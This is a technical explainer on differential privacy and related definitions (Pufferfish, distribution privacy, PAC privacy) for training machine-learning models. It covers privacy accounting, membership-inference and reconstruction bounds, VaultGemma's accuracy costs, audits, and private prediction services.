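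In tests on DP-SGD, Gopi and colleagues found that Rényi accounting considerably overestimated ε, while a method that approximates the total privacy loss with a bell curve underestimated it. Underestimating ε is the more serious mistake, because the training then provides less protection than reported. Overestimating it wastes accuracy, since lowering the computed ε from 2 to 1 through better accounting can allow four times as many passes over the data.

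### Why the number of queries does not matter

DP covers everything that anyone later computes from the weights. With the prompts and random seed fixed, any set of outputs, such as all conversations that mention a certain patient, corresponds to the set of weights that produce those outputs. The definition's inequality applies to every set of training results, including this set of weights, so it also applies to the outputs with the same ε and δ. The same argument covers any number of queries, as well as rounding the weights, publishing them, or training them further on unrelated data.

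Abadi and colleagues assume an observer who has the model's weights, fully knows the training method, and may have supplied every training record except the one being protected.

The guarantee does not cover patient files that a chatbot looks up while answering, or a tokenizer built without DP, such as the one VaultGemma shares with earlier Gemma models. If the hospital trains a second model on the same dialogues, the two models' privacy losses add up.

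### What ε allows an observer to do

In the membership inference game, the record is equally likely to be in or out. Let a be the average of the observer's success rates in the two cases. Applying the definition once in each direction and averaging the two inequalities gives a ≤ e^ε(1 − a) + δ, so

a ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, with δ close to zero, that limit is 73.1%. A different starting belief gives a different limit. DP also limits how well an observer can guess a secret within a record. If the model wasn't trained on a record containing a random four-digit PIN, the observer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN. Training on the record can raise that chance to at most e^ε/10,000 + δ. The table ignores δ and uses the add-or-remove definition.

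| ε | Best membership accuracy at even odds | Highest belief in membership, starting from 1% | Best chance of guessing the PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% | 0.074% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 30% |

An ε too large to limit membership inference can therefore still protect a long secret. For the patient's 40-bit number, ε = 8 limits the chance of recovery to about 3 in a billion, plus δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 1 in 100,000, almost all of it from δ.

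Developers often accept values of ε for which the membership bound is nearly useless. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, quote the privacy tiers proposed in *How to DP-fy ML* (2023): strong up to ε = 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak above that. They point out that the case for the "reasonable" range rests on common practice and experience with attacks, not on the guarantee itself.

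Mutual information gives a limit for the whole training set. Bun and Steinke proved that if a procedure satisfies zero-concentrated DP with parameter ρ, then for n independent records

I(S;W) ≤ ρn nats.

A pure guarantee (δ = 0) gives ρ = ε²/2, so the limit is ε²n/2. By the chain rule, the total is a sum of one term per record, each at most ρ. At ε = 1, the hospital's 15,000 dialogues could leak up to 7,500 nats in total, or about 0.7 bits per dialogue. If the dialogues are independent once the source is known, the same limit applies to I(S;W|P), the information about the particular records.

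If the records are not independent, the limit is ρn², or ε²n²/2, which is 112.5 million nats for the hospital. The limit is this large because records may share a secret, and changing all n of them can have a much larger effect than changing one. A pure guarantee also gives a simpler limit of εn nats, here 15,000, because changing n records can change any probability by at most a factor of e^(εn). The squared limit is therefore useful mainly for procedures that have a ρ but no pure ε, such as those that add bell-curve noise.

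None of these formulas for mutual information follows from ε alone when δ is above zero. A procedure that published the entire training set with probability δ would satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy and leak δ times the entropy of the training set.

Bourne and Allison avoid this problem for DP-SGD by calculating directly from q and σ. For each step, they compute the KL divergence between the distribution of the noise alone and a mixture in which the record shifts the noise with probability q, and then they add up the results. For the hospital's run, the total is about 0.032 nats, or 0.047 bits, per dialogue. The inequality that links KL divergence to total variation distance then limits the accuracy of guessing membership at even odds to about 56%. The limit calculated from the summary figures ε = 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would be 78%, because those figures mainly reflect rare, unusually revealing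 results.

Bourne and Allison combine this information limit with an estimate of how varied the records are to get a minimum for an attacker's average error in reconstructing a record. They report this minimum as a fraction of the error of the best guess made without the model, so 1 means the model gives no help. On photographs of celebrities with ε = 16, the minimum was 0.51 for an attacker who sees every training step and knows every other record. The classifier's accuracy was 96.1%, about one percentage point lower than without DP. At ε = 8, the minimum was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four image datasets.

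At ε = 16 the membership bound is practically 100%, but the reconstruction result shows that a large ε can still protect the content of records. That result is an average over the population, so some people's photographs may be easier to reconstruct. Bourne and Allison also assume that records come independently from one source, which fits photographs better than text with many repeated passages.

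### What privacy costs a language model

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open model trained from the start with DP. According to its technical report, the developers trained it on the same 13-trillion-token data mixture as the larger Gemma 2 27B. Training took 100,000 steps with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. A numerical accountant gave ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

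The noise multiplier is small, so much of the protection comes from sampling. If 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence enters about four of the 100,000 batches. Bourne and Allison's formula then gives an average leakage of at most 0.0016 bits for a sequence unrelated to the rest, and limits membership accuracy to about 51%, whereas ε = 2 alone would allow 88%. By the same count, δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences, so it does not meet the usual recommendation that it be smaller.

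The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer model of similar size without DP, and with GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

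Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now yields models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer design and different training data may explain some of the gap between it and VaultGemma. Private training also takes more computation. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over its data, and Sinha and McKenna found that, for a given amount of computation, DP training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than without DP.

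Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked the models to write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which had the same data mixture as VaultGemma but is about twice as large. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although Wikipedia's articles on these topics appeared after it was trained. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-2 and 51.9% for Gemma 3.

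A hospital would more likely fine-tune an existing model with DP, which protects only the fine-tuning data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles split into sequences of 512 tokens. On AI topics that GPT-J had mostly never seen, ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 32.9% to 37.7%. With DP, accuracy was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so private fine-tuning taught the model few new facts or none. The automated checker that produced these scores often disagreed with human judges, but the judges also found more unsupported claims in the articles written by the privately fine-tuned model.

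Ramesh and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to see how often a fact must recur before a model learns it. Over 15 passes of ordinary training, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With differentially private training at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model did not learn even facts repeated that often. The experiment used only 30 different facts, and much larger batches would probably reduce the repetitions needed.

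Some loss of rare facts is unavoidable because DP makes the model nearly independent of any single record. Brown and colleagues' lower bounds on memorisation are consistent with this. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models also often make false statements in place of the missing facts. In their fine-tuned models, DP spread probability over more possible next tokens, which may make wrong continuations more likely.

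Work on larger models has focused on fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for DP training, reports that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. For private pretraining, it still cites the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues also used VaultGemma to test private pretraining in September 2026.

### What an audit can show

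A programming error can invalidate the guarantee without visibly affecting the model. *JAX-Privacy* warns that the parts of a DP implementation must fit together closely, which makes an implementation hard to verify and hard to build correctly inside existing training software. An audit tests the finished procedure by attacking it.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a certain planted record and 1,000 without it, and an attack then claims that the record was present in 20% of the first group and 1% of the second. The definition requires

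ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ)/false positive rate),

so ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence reduces this to about 2.3. If the hospital had claimed ε = 1.26, its software or its accounting would be wrong.

The result is a lower bound because a better attack might distinguish the two groups more reliably. The number of trials also limits how high a lower bound an audit can establish. Even a perfect attack on these 2,000 models could not establish an ε above about 5.6, because an attack with a false alarm rate of 0.4% could still produce no false alarms in 1,000 models.

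Training thousands of language models is too expensive, so some auditors plant many artificial records, called canaries, in a single training run. In *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025) point out that such audits still depend on a particular attack and measure leakage of only the planted records. VaultGemma's developers tested about a million real passages, giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. However, a model could pass this test and still reveal which sequences were in its training data.

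Abdelghafar and colleagues propose an attack-independent score for every real training record. At each training step, the score measures how much the record's gradient stands out from those of other records. They prove an upper bound on the information the weights hold about whether a record was used, and this bound rises with the sum of the record's scores across steps. The score strongly predicted which sequences an attack could extract. But the practical version compares a record only with others in its batch, not with all the records that could have been in the training set, so it is better suited to finding the most exposed records than to proving that the rest are safe.

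## Does differential privacy hide facts about the training distribution?

Differential privacy (DP) hides a fact about the training distribution only if few training records depend on it. DP was never meant to hide facts about the distribution. If a medical study finds that smoking causes lung disease, an insurer who reads it may charge every smoker more, including those who weren't in the study. DP limits how much one person's record can change the result, so it doesn't prevent this harm, and it also lets smokers read the study and quit. Dwork and Naor (2010) write in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that they "specifically aim to disclose aggregate information about large groups".

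### Why a useful release cannot hide everything

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stricter goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful database can meet this goal. In their example, someone knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can then work out her height from a database that gives average heights, even if she is not in it.

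The general proof derives a secret key from the database's answers. Suppose the hospital publishes statistics that nobody could have predicted. Someone who knows the data derives a key, a string of random-looking digits, from those statistics, adds it to a patient's secret number, and posts the result. The post is meaningless on its own, but anyone who also has the statistics can derive the key, subtract it, and read the number. If the published statistics contain noise, a more elaborate method still recovers the same key from slightly different versions of them.

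The proof assumes that the data nearly always contain a secret of some length ℓ, and that the release alone almost never exposes one. The statistics must also be hard to guess, with a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ bits plus a safety margin. Min-entropy is the logarithm of one over the probability of the most likely value. If the secret is a patient's 40-bit number and the statistics are exact, 160 bits of min-entropy are enough to make the key almost perfectly random. Dwork and Naor admit that their observer is "arguably contrived", because someone with access to the data has to construct the hint. The theorem shows that a harmful hint always exists, but doesn't show that anyone is likely to have it.

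Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala reached a similar conclusion in their 2011 "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a release is accurate enough to tell two particular datasets apart, and a patient has HIV in only one of them. An observer who already knows that one of the two is the real dataset learns whether the patient has HIV. The theorem assumes only that the release is at least this useful, and it allows observers to hold any belief about how the data arose. To protect against all such observers, a release would have to look nearly the same for any two datasets, however different. Kifer and Machanavajjhala called this free-lunch privacy. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that it is equivalent to capping the pointwise maximal leakage about every record under every possible distribution of the data.

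DP avoids the problem by comparing the situation with a person's record to the one without it. But to conclude that an observer learns little about the person, we also need an assumption about the data. As *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) recounts, Kifer and Machanavajjhala showed that DP is equivalent to protecting each record against an observer who believes the records are independent.

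An observer can learn much more about a person when the dataset contains related records. Wu, Xia and He (2017), in *Information Theory of Data Privacy*, give the example of a genetic database that contains the records of an old man and his 100 descendants. They proved that with n related records, ε-DP can let an observer's belief about one person grow by a factor of up to about e^(nε). For these 101 people and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 24,000, compared with 1.1 for independent records. The limit is higher because his descendants' records also contain information about him, even though his own record still has little effect on the result.

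### Counting the records that differ

DP limits what a model reveals about its source, and we can calculate the limit by comparing samples from two possible sources. Suppose a survey of n = 1,000 people comes from one of two populations that are alike except that 20% of the first smoke and 30% of the second do. The total variation distance between the two distributions of a single record is τ = 0.1. If we replace each non-smoker in a sample from the first population, with probability 1/8, by a random smoker, we get a sample from the second population that differs from the original in nτ = 100 records on average. No other way of pairing the samples gives a lower average.

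**Group privacy** extends the DP guarantee to several records by changing them one at a time. If two datasets x and y differ in k records, then

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^(kε) Pr[M(y) ∈ E] + kδe^((k−1)ε).

Here ε is defined for replacing one record, so an ε defined for adding or removing one must be doubled first. With k near nτ and δ = 0, the factor is about e^(εnτ), so differential privacy guarantees little once εnτ is much above 1.

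The number of differing records varies from sample to sample, but for independent records and δ = 0 there is a precise version. Hold all records but one fixed, and let the last come from either distribution. The two distributions agree on all but a fraction τ of their probability, and changing the record can raise the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε. Switching the distribution of this one record therefore raises it by a factor of at most 1 + τ(e^ε − 1). Switching all n records in turn gives a factor of at most

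(1 + τ(e^ε − 1))ⁿ ≤ e^(nτ(e^ε − 1)),

which is close to e^(εnτ) when ε is small.

Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2020), in *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam*, proved a more general result, a private version of a method named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Any private test that tries to tell two sources apart has two error rates, one for each source. The larger of them is at least

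**½ max{1 − TV, 0.9e^(−10εD) − 10Dδ},**

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the whole sample, and D is the average number of records in which paired samples differ. The first term is the error that remains without any privacy, because the data are limited. The second comes from DP. This version covers δ above zero and records that depend on one another.

The constants 0.9 and 10 come from a cautious step in the proof. By Markov's inequality, the paired samples differ in more than 10D records less than 10% of the time. Acharya and colleagues ignore those cases and apply group privacy to the rest as if the samples always differed in 10D records.

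The table shows how accurately an observer of the survey could guess the share of smokers if both values were equally likely beforehand and δ = 0. In the last column, the survey publishes the number of smokers plus noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked, symmetric curve) of scale 1/ε, and the observer guesses 30% if that number is above 250.

| ε | εnτ | Limit from private Le Cam | Limit from switching records in turn | Achieved with the noisy count |
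|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 83% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| 0.01 | 1 | over 99.9% | 73% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The noisy count nearly reaches the tighter limit, so no general theorem could guarantee much more protection in this case. The private Le Cam bound depends on the right quantity, εD, but its constants make it too weak for setting ε in practice.

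Statisticians usually read such bounds as statements about how much data they need. *Differentially Private Testing of Identity and Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2017) proved that an ε-DP test with an error of at most 10% requires D to be at least of order 1/ε, so n must be at least of order 1/(τε). *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (2018) gives the number of records needed for any two distributions, up to constant factors. It also identifies the values of ε at which a private test needs about as much data as an ordinary one. At those values, DP does almost nothing to help someone hide a fact about the source.

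Every procedure with pure ε-DP limits what an observer can learn about the source of independent records, as shown above. Papers on this subject often say that DP gives no guarantee at all for properties of the source, which is mathematically wrong but nearly right at the values of ε that developers use. For a large dataset and ε of 1 or more, the DP limit on the observer's accuracy is less than one percentage point below a limit that holds for every model, private or not. The DP limit is low only if nτ is small, and in that case the training set itself seldom contains much evidence. To hide a five-point difference in the share of women among the hospital's 15,000 dialogues, ε would have to be about 0.001.

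A privately trained model may reveal less than a noisy count does, because the noise affects all its weights and nobody designed it to report the number of smokers. But DP does not guarantee that it will reveal less.

### Definitions for a chosen property

Some data owners want to hide a property of the whole dataset. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2023) gives the example of Lebanon, where the 1932 census revealed the country's religious make-up. The subject is so sensitive that Lebanon has not held a national census since.

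Most definitions for such cases build on **Pufferfish privacy**, a later framework by Kifer and Machanavajjhala. The owner lists pairs of statements that observers should not be able to tell apart, such as "50% of the patients are women" and "55% of the patients are women". The owner also chooses a set Θ of distributions that stand for what observers might believe about the data. A procedure M is Pufferfish private if, for every pair (s₁, s₂), every θ in Θ and every set E of results,

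Pr[M(X) ∈ E | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(X) ∈ E | s₂, θ] + δ.

If δ = 0 and an observer's beliefs are in Θ, the result can change the observer's odds between the two statements by a factor of at most e^ε. Unlike in DP, the dataset X is random here, so natural variation in the data can replace some of the added noise.

The definitions below differ in what they treat as secret and in what they assume about the observer.

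| Definition | Secret | Assumed beliefs | How the owner protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pufferfish | Any chosen pair of statements about the data | Any distribution in a chosen set | Noise scaled to how far the secret can shift the answer |
| Dataset attribute privacy | A function of one column, such as the share of patients with a disease | Independent records, with possible links between columns | Gaussian noise |
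| Distributional attribute privacy | A parameter of the source, such as the probability of the disease | A known network of dependencies between columns | Noise scaled to the parameter's influence on the answer |
| Distribution privacy | Which of two distributions produced the dataset | Chosen pairs of distributions | Noise scaled to the difference between the two distributions of answers |
| Statistic maximal leakage | A known function of the source | Any prior over a finite set of sources | Coarser values, or random replacement |

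In *Attribute Privacy*, Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021) distinguish facts about a dataset from facts about the distribution it came from, because an owner may need to hide only one kind. For example, the prevalence of a disease may be public, while a hospital wants to hide how many of its own patients have it. Their Gaussian mechanism assumes that the columns jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, and that both the secret and the published answer are simple totals or averages. They also show how to adjust the guarantee when the distribution is only approximately Gaussian.

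Song and colleagues introduced the general tool for Pufferfish, the Wasserstein mechanism, in 2017. It compares the answer's distributions under two secrets and finds the way of turning one into the other that minimizes the longest distance any probability has to move. If that distance is W, Laplace noise of scale W/ε is enough. A few extreme values can make W very large. In an example by Chen and Ohrimenko, a tenth of the probability has to move from 100 to 3, so W is 97. If the owner accepts δ = 0.1 and ignores that tenth, W falls to 1.

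Computing W is often too slow. If the two distributions of answers differ only in position, Chen and Ohrimenko's Expected Value Mechanism scales the noise to the distance between their averages. One variant adds noise only in the direction the answers shift when the secret changes. In *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2024), Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues extended the Wasserstein mechanism to many other kinds of noise and proved that distribution privacy and Pufferfish are equivalent, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

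**Statistic maximal leakage** is a version of maximal leakage for one specified secret. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024) define it in *Statistic Maximal Leakage* as the worst case over all the prior beliefs an observer might hold. Suppose the share of women could be any of 100 values, and the hospital publishes only which of four ranges it falls in. The leakage is then at most 2 bits, so an observer who starts with a 1% chance of guessing the exact value ends with at most a 4% chance.

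A yes-or-no secret is harder to protect this way. A release with no randomness and more than one possible result always scores the maximum of 1 bit, because some observer could already know that only two sources are possible and that they differ in both the secret and the published result, so the result would reveal the secret. To score lower, the hospital would need a randomized release, such as randomized response, which sometimes replaces the true value with another one. In the problem Wang and colleagues studied, publishing coarser values distorted tables of data less than randomized response did at practical levels of privacy.

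### What hiding a property costs

Chen and Ohrimenko tested distribution privacy on records from the 1994 US census. They drew groups of 100 people and published five statistics for each: average age, years of education and weekly working hours, and the numbers of women and of people who had never married. An attacker trained a simple classifier on the statistics of 200 similar groups, then used it to guess whether 45% or 55% of a group earned more than $50,000. The classifier was right 75% of the time with no defence, and near 50% of the time with the mechanisms set to ε = 0.1.

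The result agrees with the theory, since ε = 0.1 limits any attack to about 52.5%. At ε = 1 the limit is 73%, barely below what this attack achieved with no defence, although a stronger attack might have done better on the unprotected statistics.

The mechanisms greatly reduced accuracy. The next table gives the combined error across the five statistics (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) when the mechanisms hid a ten-point difference in the share of high earners, with δ = 0.001.

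| Method | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in every direction | 177 | 35 | 7.1 |
| Gaussian noise in one direction, allowing for natural variation | 70 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Group DP for all 100 people | 7,395 | 1,540 | 293 |

The two counts can't exceed 100, so an error of 177 makes the statistics almost worthless. The error roughly doubles when ε halves, so at ε = 0.1, where the attack failed, the basic mechanism's error would be about 350. Adding noise in one direction is less destructive, because combinations of the statistics that don't reveal income stay accurate.

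This comparison overstates the error group DP needs. A group with 45 high earners and a group with 55 can have 90 people in common, so by the pairing argument group DP only has to protect sets of ten people. That would cut its error at ε = 1 from 1,540 to about 154. The basic mechanism's error is still more than four times smaller than that, and the one-direction version's error is more than eleven times smaller.

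This remaining advantage depends on a model of the data. Chen and Ohrimenko assumed that the five statistics follow bell curves with the same spread whatever the share of high earners, and they estimated those curves from 1,000 sampled groups for each setting. They calculated that the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2λ if the true probabilities of the answers differ from the assumed ones by a factor of at most e^λ. The pairing argument for group DP does not need bell curves.

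### Repeated releases

Training a model takes thousands of steps, and each step uses the data again. DP's ε values add up over these steps, but Pufferfish's may not. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. Suppose a database contains one yes-or-no diagnosis for each of three patients, and the observer considers every combination equally likely. A procedure tosses a coin each time it runs. On heads, it reveals whether the second and third patients have the same diagnosis as the first. On tails, it reveals whether the number of positive diagnoses is odd or even.

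Neither answer alone changes the observer's belief about any single patient, so one run is perfectly private, with ε = 0. Both answers together reveal all three diagnoses, and getting both takes only three runs on average. Bai and colleagues found that adding more secrets or more possible beliefs does not reliably prevent such failures. If the owner allows every belief in which the records are independent, Pufferfish becomes ordinary DP and composes over repeated runs, but the owner loses the benefit of realistic assumptions.

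Bai and colleagues also proved which conditions a group of Pufferfish procedures must satisfy for their ε values to add up, assuming finitely many possible datasets and results. For every dataset in which the first statement of a pair is true, the probability of each result must be at most e^ε times a weighted geometric average of its probabilities under datasets in which the second statement is true. If these conditions must also still hold after any later processing of the results, they reduce to inequalities like those of DP, each involving only two datasets.

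The two datasets may differ in a single record when the secret is about one person, but they must differ in at least ten when the secret is whether 45 or 55 people in a group of 100 have high incomes. Making such a guarantee compose therefore reintroduces a form of group privacy, which Pufferfish's assumptions were supposed to make unnecessary.

Bai and colleagues build procedures that meet the conditions by starting from DP for each entry in a table and converting its ε into a Pufferfish guarantee. The conversion uses an "influence curve", which gives how strongly the secret can still influence the remaining entries once a given number of the most affected ones are set aside. In their example, one person's infection strongly affects close family, affects friends less, and hardly affects acquaintances. An upper bound on the curve is enough for a valid guarantee, but a loose bound requires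 more noise. In tests on Markov chains, in which each value depends on the one before it, the new method answered some queries much more accurately than earlier Pufferfish methods whose guarantees also add up.

Pierquin and colleagues analyse a whole training run at once instead of summing over its steps. Their proof requires updates that don't move nearby sets of weights further apart. This holds for suitable convex problems, such as fitting some simple linear models, but not in general for training a language model.

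## What does PAC privacy bound, and what does it assume?

PAC privacy limits how much a released result can improve anyone's chance of guessing something about the data behind it. Like Pufferfish, it assumes a distribution for the data. Its main attraction is that a computer can work out how much noise a procedure needs by running it many times, so nobody has to find a new proof for each procedure. In its usual form, it assumes that the observer already knows the distribution, so its guarantee doesn't cover facts about the distribution itself, such as the share of women among the hospital's patients.

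### The game and its bound

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) studies when an observer must fail to infer information about a dataset from the output of a procedure run on it. A data owner draws a dataset X from a distribution D, runs a procedure M on it, and gives the output M(X) to an observer. The observer knows D and M, has unlimited computing power, and returns a guess about X. A rule ρ, fixed in advance, determines whether the guess counts as a success. The procedure is (δ, ρ, D)-PAC private if no observer can succeed with probability 1 − δ or more.

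The rule can require the observer to name a patient's 40-bit number, to reconstruct a photograph to within a certain error, or to say whether one dialogue is in the dataset. Some of these tasks are easy even without the result. Let p₀ be the best chance of success for someone who knows only D and M, and p the chance after seeing M(X). Xiao and Devadas proved that, whatever the rule,

**p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(X;M(X)).**

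The left side is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities p and p₀. It is zero when the result does not help and grows as p rises above p₀.

The proof compares the real game with a dummy game in which the observer receives a result computed from another dataset, freshly drawn from D. The KL divergence between the two games' distributions of the pair (true dataset, result received) is, by definition, the mutual information I(X;M(X)). Making a guess and checking it processes that pair, and processing cannot increase a KL divergence. The KL divergence between the two games' distributions of success and failure is therefore at most I(X;M(X)). In the dummy game the result is independent of the true dataset, so the observer succeeds with probability at most p₀. Replacing that probability with p₀ can only make the divergence smaller, which gives the theorem.

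Suppose a record is equally likely to be any of 100 candidates, and the result leaks 1 nat. Then p₀ is 1%, and solving the inequality gives p ≤ 36%. The bound is exact in this case, because a procedure that outputs the true candidate 35.7% of the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, leaks 1 nat. The limit is lower when the dataset holds many independent records and the procedure treats them all alike, because the 1 nat is then the total leakage about all of them. Xiao and Devadas calculate that the limit for guessing any one record is 17% with 10 records and 6% with 50.

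Like other caps on total leakage, this one protects long secrets much better than yes-or-no facts. If the result leaks at most a quarter of a nat, an observer has at most a 1.1% chance of guessing a random 40-bit number, but can infer membership with up to 84% accuracy when the prior odds are even. A cap of 0.69 nats (1 bit) or more does not limit how accurately an observer can infer a yes-or-no fact with even prior odds.

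### From a budget to noise

Once the owner has chosen a budget B, in nats, the automatic procedure has three steps:

1. Draw many datasets from D and run M on each.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix of the results. This identifies a set of perpendicular directions and gives the variance of the results along each, λ₁, λ₂ and so on.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the real result, with variance σᵢ² = √λᵢ (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d) / 2B along direction i.

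For a single number, the formula reduces to Var/(2B). If the number's standard deviation across datasets is 1, a budget of 0.01 nats requires noise with a standard deviation of about 7.

The formula works because, for a given covariance, results with Gaussian noise added leak the most information when the results are also Gaussian. The leakage is therefore at most half the sum of ln(1 + λᵢ/σᵢ²). This is less than half the sum of λᵢ/σᵢ², which equals B for this choice of noise.

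A stable procedure, which gives nearly the same result for every dataset that D is likely to produce, has small λ values and needs little noise. A result with thousands of coordinates can also need little noise if it varies in only a few directions. DP, by contrast, normally sets its noise by the largest change that any possible record could cause.

Xiao and Devadas tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The procedure averaged a random half of the photographs, pixel by pixel. For a budget of 1 nat, the noise had to have an average length of 0.28, compared with 17.7 under a worst-case calculation. They also trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits. Adding noise to its 24,790 weights, again for a budget of 1 nat, lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%.

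One nat is enough to reveal with certainty whether a particular photograph was used, so these examples do not show that every individual is strongly protected. The average photograph is better protected. If the owner includes each of the 60,000 photographs independently, the amounts of information revealed about each one add up to at most 1 nat, which limits the average accuracy of membership inference to 50.3%.

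The owner also has to estimate the covariance from a limited number of runs. Xiao and Devadas prove that the noise is sufficient to any chosen level of confidence, provided the results have a bounded size. But the number of runs grows with the number of coordinates, so this method is impractical for a billion weights. They also offer a method that avoids this growth but adds the same amount of noise in every direction. For the average photograph, it needed noise of length 3.94, about 14 times as much.

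Weights are also a poor target because two models trained on slightly different data can have very different weights and still give almost the same answers.

### Answering a stream of queries

In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) therefore keep the weights secret and add noise to each answer. They start from a fixed pool of records and form 128 subsets so that every record is in exactly 64 of them. They train one model on each subset, then choose one subset at random as the secret. The observer knows the pool, all 128 subsets and the training method, but not which subset was chosen. Before any query, the observer has exactly a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a given record is in the secret subset.

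For each query, all 128 models classify the input. Each answer is a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. The service calculates the covariance of the 128 lists, adds noise based on that covariance to the secret model's list, and publishes the class with the highest resulting value. It can calculate the covariance exactly because there are only 128 possible training sets.

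Observers can choose later queries based on earlier answers, which makes it unsafe to keep setting the noise from the original covariance. Suppose the query is whether a photograph shows a cat, and one model outputs yes while the other 127 output no. If all 128 are equally likely to be the secret one, the answer has a variance of about 0.008. But suppose earlier answers have left only two equally likely candidates, including the model that outputs yes. For this observer the variance is 0.25, about 32 times as large, so noise based on the original variance would be far too weak.

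The service solves this by tracking what an ideal observer would believe. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each subset is the secret one, then uses the new probabilities to set the noise for the next answer. Because the service sets the noise for those beliefs, each answer adds at most b nats to what the observer already knows. By the chain rule, the total leakage after T queries is at most bT.

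Earlier PAC privacy results did not achieve this for a fixed secret and an adaptive observer. According to Zhu and colleagues, the best of them either had a bound that grew with the square of the number of queries or required enough noise for the worst possible beliefs, which loses the advantage of a stable procedure.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The middle column is for models trained on half the pool with no added noise, and the last is for a budget of 2⁻³² nats per query.

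| Task | Whole pool, no noise | Half the pool, no noise | Half the pool, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 97.37 | 95.80 | 87.79 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 84.02 | 77.79 | 56.11 |
| AG News (news topics, 4 classes) | 91.61 | 90.44 | 79.25 |
| IMDb (film reviews, 2 classes) | 87.10 | 85.13 | 69.10 |
| Census income (2 classes) | 87.39 | 87.17 | 85.84 |

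At this budget, a million queries leak at most 0.00023 nats, so no observer can infer membership with more than 51.08% accuracy. This accuracy bound would reach 73.1%, the limit that DP gives at ε = 1, after about 477 million queries.

Accuracy hardly changed when Zhu and colleagues cut the budget from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻³² nats. When all 128 models agree, the variance is zero and the service adds no noise, however small the budget. When they disagree, the noise is so large that the published answer is close to a random pick among the classes that at least one model chose. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on how often all the models agree. The models' confidence scores are much less stable than their labels, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 33.41% when the service added noise to the scores instead.

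Zhu and colleagues also attacked the service, using the best possible rule for inferring membership from a given series of answers. At 2⁻³² nats per query, the attack did no better than chance after a million queries. At 2⁻¹⁶ nats, where the bound no longer rules out an attack that is always right, it was right 64.9% of the time. The attack queried only photographs from the pool, and better-chosen queries might reveal more.

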